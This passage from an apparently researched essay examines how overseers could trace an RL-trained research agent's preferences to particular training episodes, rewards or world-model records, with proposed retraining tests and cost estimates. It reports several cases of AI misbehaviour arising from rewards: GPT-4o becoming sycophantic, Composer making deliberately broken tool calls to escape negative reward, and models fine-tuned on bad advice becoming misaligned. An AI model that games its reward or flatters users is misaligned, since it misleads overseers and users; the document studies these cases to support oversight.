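In their cleanest test, they had the world model score one trained proposer's proposals twice, once with the initial records and once with the calibrated ones, so they didn't need to compare runs. At step 96, the world model ordered 61% of proposal pairs correctly with the calibrated records and 46% with the initial ones, which is slightly worse than guessing. Since the proposals were identical, the difference must come from the records, apart from any randomness in the world model's answers.

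The same test would work for a single record. An overseer could delete the OLMo result, rescore the proposals that used the token-mixing change, and see whether the reward went back to −0.6. Each prediction would cost three or four cents, based on the costs Lin and colleagues report. The test would establish the link from the record to the reward, but showing that the preference would not have formed without the record would still take another training run.

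The world model's output could suggest which records to delete first, because its instructions require it to list the past experiments that support or count against each prediction. Lin and colleagues do not analyse these lists. Deletion is still the better test, because a language model's stated reasons may differ from what changed its prediction.

A third preference can be traced clearly to a reward, but not to a particular experiment. The world model rewarded one type of optimizer, which orthogonalises its momentum, on OLMo-3 and Qwen3 tasks but penalised it on NanoChat. The proposer's choices shifted accordingly, with the optimizer's share of proposals rising from 7% to 78% on OLMo-3 and falling to zero on NanoChat. Both shifts were good decisions. On held-out prompts, the optimizer improved 93% of the OLMo-3 proposals that used it.

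But the world model may not have needed records to predict this. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment on NanoChat with a variant of Muon, an optimizer of the same type. NanoChat's reference setup already uses Muon. The measured change was −0.036 bits per byte, and their world model predicted −0.035 without any records. A simple predictor that averaged similar experiments from other settings predicted a gain of 0.018. The proposer's preference in optimizers could therefore come largely from what the world model learned in pre-training, where there are no experimental records to delete.

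### Why scores for rollouts would miss the record

The OLMo record has no log-probability gradient for an attribution method to score. Lin and colleagues put calibration results only into the world model's context, never directly into the proposer's prompts, and the proposer does not train on their text. The record changes the advantages of other rollouts instead. For a target function $f$, its first-order effect in one update is proportional to

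$$\sum_i\big[\hat A_i(M)-\hat A_i(M\setminus z)\big]\,\nabla f(\theta)^\top\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s_i),$$

where $\hat A_i(M\setminus z)$ is the advantage that rollout $y_i$ would have had without record $z$, and $s_i$ is its prompt. The gradients are the same as in TracIn. The difference in advantages is what ordinary attribution software lacks, and calculating it takes a second set of predictions.

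Suppose one of eight proposals uses the token-mixing change and the other seven have a reward of 0. With the record, that proposal's reward is 0.8 and its advantage is 0.7. Without the record, its reward is −0.6 and its advantage is about −0.53, so the update discourages the change instead of encouraging it.

A gradient method would correctly give this rollout a high score for the preference. But an overseer could not fix the problem by removing the highest-scoring rollouts and resuming training, because the next proposals with the same change would get the same reward. Removing the record would stop these rewards, but the predicted gains already in the training prompts would remain.

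The conflict is even sharper in the seven NanoChat trials. The coding agent ran them because the world model had rated them highly. If the proposer also trained on those samples, each one probably made the batch-size change more likely when used as a rollout, then helped make it much less likely when used as a record. A score based on the rollout alone would have the wrong sign for the experiment's total effect.

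Calibration also mostly tests ideas that the world model already rates highly. If the model wrongly predicted a poor result for a good idea, the idea would rarely be tested, and the proposer would learn to avoid it without any experimental evidence against it. *JANUS* (2026) goes further and uses a research world model to filter proposals before anyone runs them. New results update the model, but an idea that it filters out produces no result of its own.

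The world model in *MLE-World* (2026) predicts a program's output from the program and the conditions in which it will run, with no earlier experiments in the prompt. A past experiment can influence its predictions only through its weights, so to trace that influence an overseer would need training data attribution for both the world model and the agent.

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* uses real runs to score about 10% of the groups and predicted rewards for the rest. It corrects the predicted rewards with a single curve fitted to all the pairs of predicted and measured scores. The curve never slopes downwards, so it can shrink the gap between two proposals but cannot reverse their order. Through this curve, seven bad trials of one change would slightly lower the rewards of all proposals with similar predicted scores, whether or not they included that change. Most of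 the correction to a particular preference would have to come from the rewards that the real runs give directly to their own groups.

### Habits traced to a reward

Developers have published a few accounts of where the habits of chatbots and coding assistants came from. They traced these habits to parts of the reward rather than to experiments.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Later, an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared RL training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

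Comparing outputs for the same task is a good choice, because GRPO-style training also depends on differences between outputs for the same prompt. But the comparison does not show that the word "goblin" itself raised the reward. Playful writing in general might have earned a higher reward, and goblins might have been common in it, but training would have reinforced the word either way.

Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to samples with it. OpenAI thinks later training on the model's own outputs helped spread the habit, and it found many examples with the creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It has since removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause and still had the habit. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the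 reward, so its evidence is the audit and the way mentions rose during training.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but together made the model sycophantic. When changes combine in this way, leaving out one at a time could give a misleading picture of the cause.

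A comparison is easier to interpret when only the reward varies. *TIGER* (2026) trains five proposers of research ideas with the same system prompt, each using a reward model of a different annotator's research taste. If their ideas differ more than they would across repeated training runs with the same reward model, the reward models are the obvious explanation. Each proposer's preferences would then trace back to an annotator's judgments, just as preferences learned from the reward Tong and colleagues used would trace back to citation counts.

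*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training the coding assistant Composer on the reactions of real users, with a new version as often as every five hours. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The team saw the editing rate falling and changed the reward function to stabilise it. This is closer to an experiment than OpenAI's audit, but there was no parallel run under the old reward.

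The team also found that Composer had begun to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. They had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so these attempts never received a negative reward. Honest failures stayed in the data and presumably pushed the model away from honest attempts. Scoring the training rollouts could not have revealed the broken calls, because the team had already removed them. The team fixed the problem by putting the discarded attempts back as negative examples.

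## What would a convincing test look like, and what would it cost?

Nobody seems to have removed a chosen set of episodes from a research agent's training and measured how its preferences changed. Lin and colleagues came closest, but their runs differed by whole batches of records. Suppose an overseer claims that a certain set of episodes from the first ten epochs caused Si and colleagues' agent to prefer replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm. A more direct test would be to train the agent again without those episodes.

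### A test for the LayerNorm preference

**The test would measure the preference on new prompts.** The published counts combine LayerNorm with checkpoint averaging, so the overseer needs a separate count for LayerNorm. The run used only one prompt for the task, so prompts with other codebases that use RMSNorm would show whether the agent has a general preference or only learned a response to that prompt.

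Half of the new prompts can define the target function for scoring episodes, and the other half can measure the outcome. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad advice and used attribution to make the resulting misalignment weaker or stronger. Scores based on half of their test questions worked about as well as scores based on all of them, so splitting the prompts should reduce accuracy only slightly.

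The overseer scores and ranks every episode from the first ten epochs, controlling for gradient size and fluency, and groups similar episodes. One group might be successful LayerNorm experiments, and another experiments that changed the attention mechanism and crashed. Without grouping, near-copies of a removed episode could hide the effect of removing it.

Software can help form the groups. Goodfire clustered training pairs by how closely they matched the changes in a model's responses to test prompts. The pairs in one cluster favoured complying with harmful requests, and those in another favoured refusing them. Clustering can therefore separate episodes on the same subject that pushed the model in opposite directions.

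Before retraining, the overseer should record the chosen group, the outcome measure and the size of effect that would confirm the claim. Otherwise someone could easily try several groups and report only the one that worked.

An agent that skips an episode in epoch 2 will not produce the logged episodes of epoch 5, some of which may belong to the group being removed. A practical solution is to restore the checkpoint from before the first removed episode and repeat the first ten epochs with the logged data, leaving out the group. The other rollouts keep their original advantages, so that only the group's own updates disappear. The agent then collects new data, so the comparison includes the group's effect on all later sampling, which a replay of the whole log would miss.

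The overseer could instead let the agent collect new data from the start and skip every update from an episode that fits the group's description. That would test whether this kind of experience causes the preference, a broader claim than one about the logged episodes.

A control arm follows the same procedure but leaves out the same number of randomly chosen episodes from each epoch. This accounts for the smaller amount of data and the timing of the removal. The random episodes should also have the same success rate as the group being tested. If that group contained only successes and the control did not, the test might only show that successes matter more than failures.

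A convincing test would repeat each arm with several seeds, and three runs per arm is probably the minimum. If removing the group had no effect, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that all three runs without it ended with weaker preferences than all three controls, because there are 20 ways to choose three runs from six. With four runs per arm, the chance falls to 1 in 70.

Three runs may still be too few. Nautiyal trained three final models with identical settings, and the strength of the planted behaviour varied between them with a standard deviation of about 2 in log-odds (after adding half a response to each count, because one model reached 100%). At that level of variation, the difference between two conditions with three runs each would have a standard error of about 1.7. The log-odds of Si and colleagues' two favoured ideas rose by about 3 over the whole run, so such a test could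 miss even the complete loss of that preference. Starting every run from the same checkpoint and early data should reduce the variation, but nobody has measured by how much. Paulo and colleagues used 12 runs per condition, combining four initialisations with three data orders.

### When removal changes nothing

If both arms end with the same preference, the group may have had no effect, or the remaining data may have been enough to produce the preference without it. The second is a serious possibility here because the two favoured ideas made up 40% of proposals before training, so the agent would keep running new LayerNorm experiments after the removal and could learn the same lesson again.

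The overseer should therefore compare the whole course of training as well as the final models. If LayerNorm's share of proposals reached half at epoch 30 in the control arm and at epoch 40 without the group, the group made the preference develop sooner but was not necessary for it. The final models might not show this, because both could be close to the maximum share by then.

Removing influential examples can have little effect when the remaining data largely makes up for their loss, as results from Paulo and colleagues show. In one experiment, they trained a model only on bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the examples lowered this only to about 40%. But when they trained models on a tenth of the data at a time, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the highest-scoring tenth than for a random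 tenth, and about 20 points lower for the lowest-scoring tenth. The scores had therefore identified examples with very different effects.

An overseer could run a similar check by training one copy of the early checkpoint on only the chosen group, and other copies on random groups of the same size and success rate. This would need no new experiments, because the log already contains the rewards. If the chosen group strengthens the preference much more than random groups do, but removing it changes little, redundancy is the likely explanation.

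If the cause is spread across many episodes, the chosen group should do little better than random episodes in both tests. A poor ranking would give the same result, so the overseer would next look for a factor that many episodes share. Blank and colleagues, for example, traced sycophancy to the choice of response writers. For the research agent, the obvious candidate is the zero reward for ideas that crash.

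A null result also needs a confidence interval. If the interval for the effect runs from −1.5 to 1.5 in log-odds and the preference rose by 3, the group could still account for up to half of that rise.

### What retraining would cost

Each epoch of the pre-training task used up to 1,024 GPUs for 25 minutes, or about 427 GPU-hours. Over 68 epochs, that comes to about 29,000 GPU-hours. The cost in the table is based on $2.50 per GPU-hour, the rate Goodfire used for H100s.

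| Test | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One complete repetition | 29,000 | $73,000 |
| Two arms with three seeds each | 174,000 | $435,000 |
| The same, with ten epochs from the log | 148,000 | $371,000 |
| The same, stopping 20 epochs after the logged data end | 51,000 | $128,000 |
| Two arms with 12 seeds each, ten epochs from the log, run to the end | 594,000 | $1.5 million |

These figures are upper estimates for the experiments because ideas that crash finish early. They exclude the cost of training Qwen3-30B and of the model that writes the code. Scoring the episodes adds almost nothing, so nearly all of the cost comes from confirming the ranking.

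A sensible first step is to run the arms for only 20 epochs after the removal. If they clearly differ by then, the overseer has good evidence that the group affected the preference, although the gap might close later. If they don't, the overseer can decide whether the remaining 38 epochs are worth paying for.

Predicted rewards make the test cheaper. Training Lin and colleagues' proposer for 96 steps took 1,131 GPU-hours and cost about $16,100, at a much higher price of $14.21 per hour for newer B200 GPUs. Two arms with three seeds each would cost about $97,000. Collecting separate calibration records for every run would add about $16,100 per run, nearly all of it for 100 real experiments, and bring the total to about $193,000, but all six runs could use the same initial records.

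Testing the batch-size change for NanoChat would cost even less. An overseer could restore the checkpoint from step 16, withhold the records of the seven trials that seem to have made the proposer less likely to suggest the change, and train until step 40, just before the next calibration. The control arm would withhold seven of the other 24 new records. Each run would take about 280 GPU-hours, so six runs would cost about $24,000, plus a few hundred dollars per run for predicted rewards. In the run with random calibration, the change's share of proposals kept growing until step 48, so a difference between the arms should be visible by step 40.

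### Cheaper ways to investigate the claim

Several other methods can produce evidence before anyone pays for retraining.

| Method | What it can find | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the log | Ideas that mention LayerNorm, with their rewards | Causes described in other words |
| Having an LLM read the log | Episodes that fit a description | Effects that the text does not reveal |
| Probes | Episodes that resemble the preference inside the model | Causes with no such resemblance |
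| Comparing checkpoints | The epochs in which the preference grew | Differences between episodes in the same epoch |
| Editing rewards or records | Whether a reward rule or a record matters | Which rollouts passed on its effect |

Searching the log takes almost no compute and should come first. The advantages show which LayerNorm ideas training reinforced, so the search gives a reasonable list of direct causes.

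Studies that compare text search with attribution disagree about which is better. In Yu and colleagues' tests with invented facts, the keyword search BM25 did well throughout. EK-FAC's share of the correct documents recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45 as the number of documents about each fact rose from 1 to 50. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero. BM25 had an advantage because each fact involved a distinctive name. The improved loss and token selection let several gradient methods catch up with BM25 on these facts.

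*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, found the opposite. It consistently corrupted the labels in its factual training data so that matching words no longer reliably identified the source. Attribution then did better than both BM25 and a comparison of the model's internal representations. On three models, BM25's top 50 results included between 24% and 31% of the relevant examples. Yu and colleagues caution that such benchmarks differ in several ways at once, but word overlap is a plausible reason for the disagreement.

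An LLM can recognise causes that a keyword search would miss. At the price per item that Goodfire paid for its LLM judge, scoring 8,700 ideas would cost about $12, though including the agent's long reasoning could make the cost several times higher. A judge works well when the responsible examples look different from the rest, but has more trouble when all the examples look alike.

Paulo and colleagues tested that harder case with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful content, which labelled all of their bad advice as unsafe. They ranked the examples by the classifier's confidence. Removing the fifth it rated most harmful did not significantly change misalignment, whereas removing the fifth with the highest influence scores reduced it. Removing the fifth it rated least harmful raised misalignment from 45% to about 47%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. An LLM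 judge that rated qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence also separated the examples less well than EK-FAC did.

In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC was still at least as good at choosing examples to remove, so recognising a bad example evidently differs from predicting how much a model will learn from it.

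The effect of an example also depends on the model. Influence scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and education advice. A judge given only the text cannot account for these differences. These results are good evidence that gradients can add information, but they come from supervised fine-tuning on fixed data, where attribution is easier than in RL.

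Attribution would add most if the cause did not resemble the preference, for example if crashes of complicated ideas had taught the agent to prefer LayerNorm. A search for LayerNorm would not find those episodes, and an LLM would be unlikely to select them unless its instructions mentioned crashes. A gradient method could score them highly even if nobody suspected them. To check this, the overseer could add a third arm to the test that removes an equally large group of episodes chosen by log search. If the preference weakens just as much in that arm, the gradients have added nothing. With three seeds and ten epochs from the log, the extra arm would cost about $186,000.

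Kowal and colleagues found that probes are much faster than influence functions. But a probe for LayerNorm would probably miss the crashes too, because it detects activations like those in LayerNorm proposals.

Comparing checkpoints can narrow the search. Sampling 128 proposals from each of 68 checkpoints would show when the preference grew on the new prompts, and it would not require running any experiments. If most of the growth came between epochs 15 and 25, episodes after epoch 25 could not have started it, but episodes before epoch 15 could have, because their effects may have taken several epochs to appear.

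The comparison can also reveal changes that nobody thought to look for. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, describes a case in which a pipeline for examining training data showed that preference training had made the model more willing to write stories about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. An overseer might likewise discover a research preference that was not on the list of behaviours to test.

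Editing the reward is the best option when the suspected cause is a rule that affected many episodes. The overseer could leave crashed ideas out of each GRPO group, recalculate the advantages and retrain on the logged data. If the preference then grew much more slowly, that would be evidence that the penalty for crashing contributed to it. This version avoids running new experiments, which a full test would need, but it measures only the effect of the change when replaying logged data.

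The edit also has to target the suspected cause. Si and colleagues added a reward penalty for similar ideas, but stopped the trial after seeing no clear gain in the first epochs. Such a penalty might hide a preference for simple ideas without changing what made complex ones fail. For systems with a research world model, deleting a record and predicting the rewards again is an edit that takes even less compute.

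### What an overseer could do with the result

If the test confirms that a group of episodes caused the preference, the overseer could continue from one of the models already trained without that group. The overseer would still need to check what else the removal changed. When Goodfire swapped the labels on suspect pairs, for example, the model became slightly worse at mathematics.

Changing an episode's reward makes more sense than removing the episode when the original reward was wrong. If an early experiment got a good score by leaking future tokens, the overseer could give it the reward for a failed run and train again from the checkpoint before it. The corrected episode would discourage the exploit, whereas removing the episode would only stop encouraging it.

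Repeating the experiment is better when the reward might be a lucky measurement. One run of the pre-training task takes 3.3 GPU-hours, or about $8 at the price above. Repeating 20 of the highest-scoring experiments five times each would cost about $830, less than 1% of the cost of the cheapest retraining test for this agent. If LayerNorm's gains held up, the preference might be reasonable even though the overseer had not expected it. The overseer could then look into why the alternatives failed.

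A confirmed result applies to the agent and run tested. Models differ in which examples influence them most, so removing the same episodes might not change another agent's preference.

An unconfirmed ranking is still useful for choosing which episodes to read, which experiments to repeat and which groups to test, but it doesn't establish that the top-ranked episodes caused the preference. Deleting episodes based on it could remove sound evidence and leave the cause in place. Repeating the experiments costs little and gives the overseer better measurements even if the ranking is wrong.
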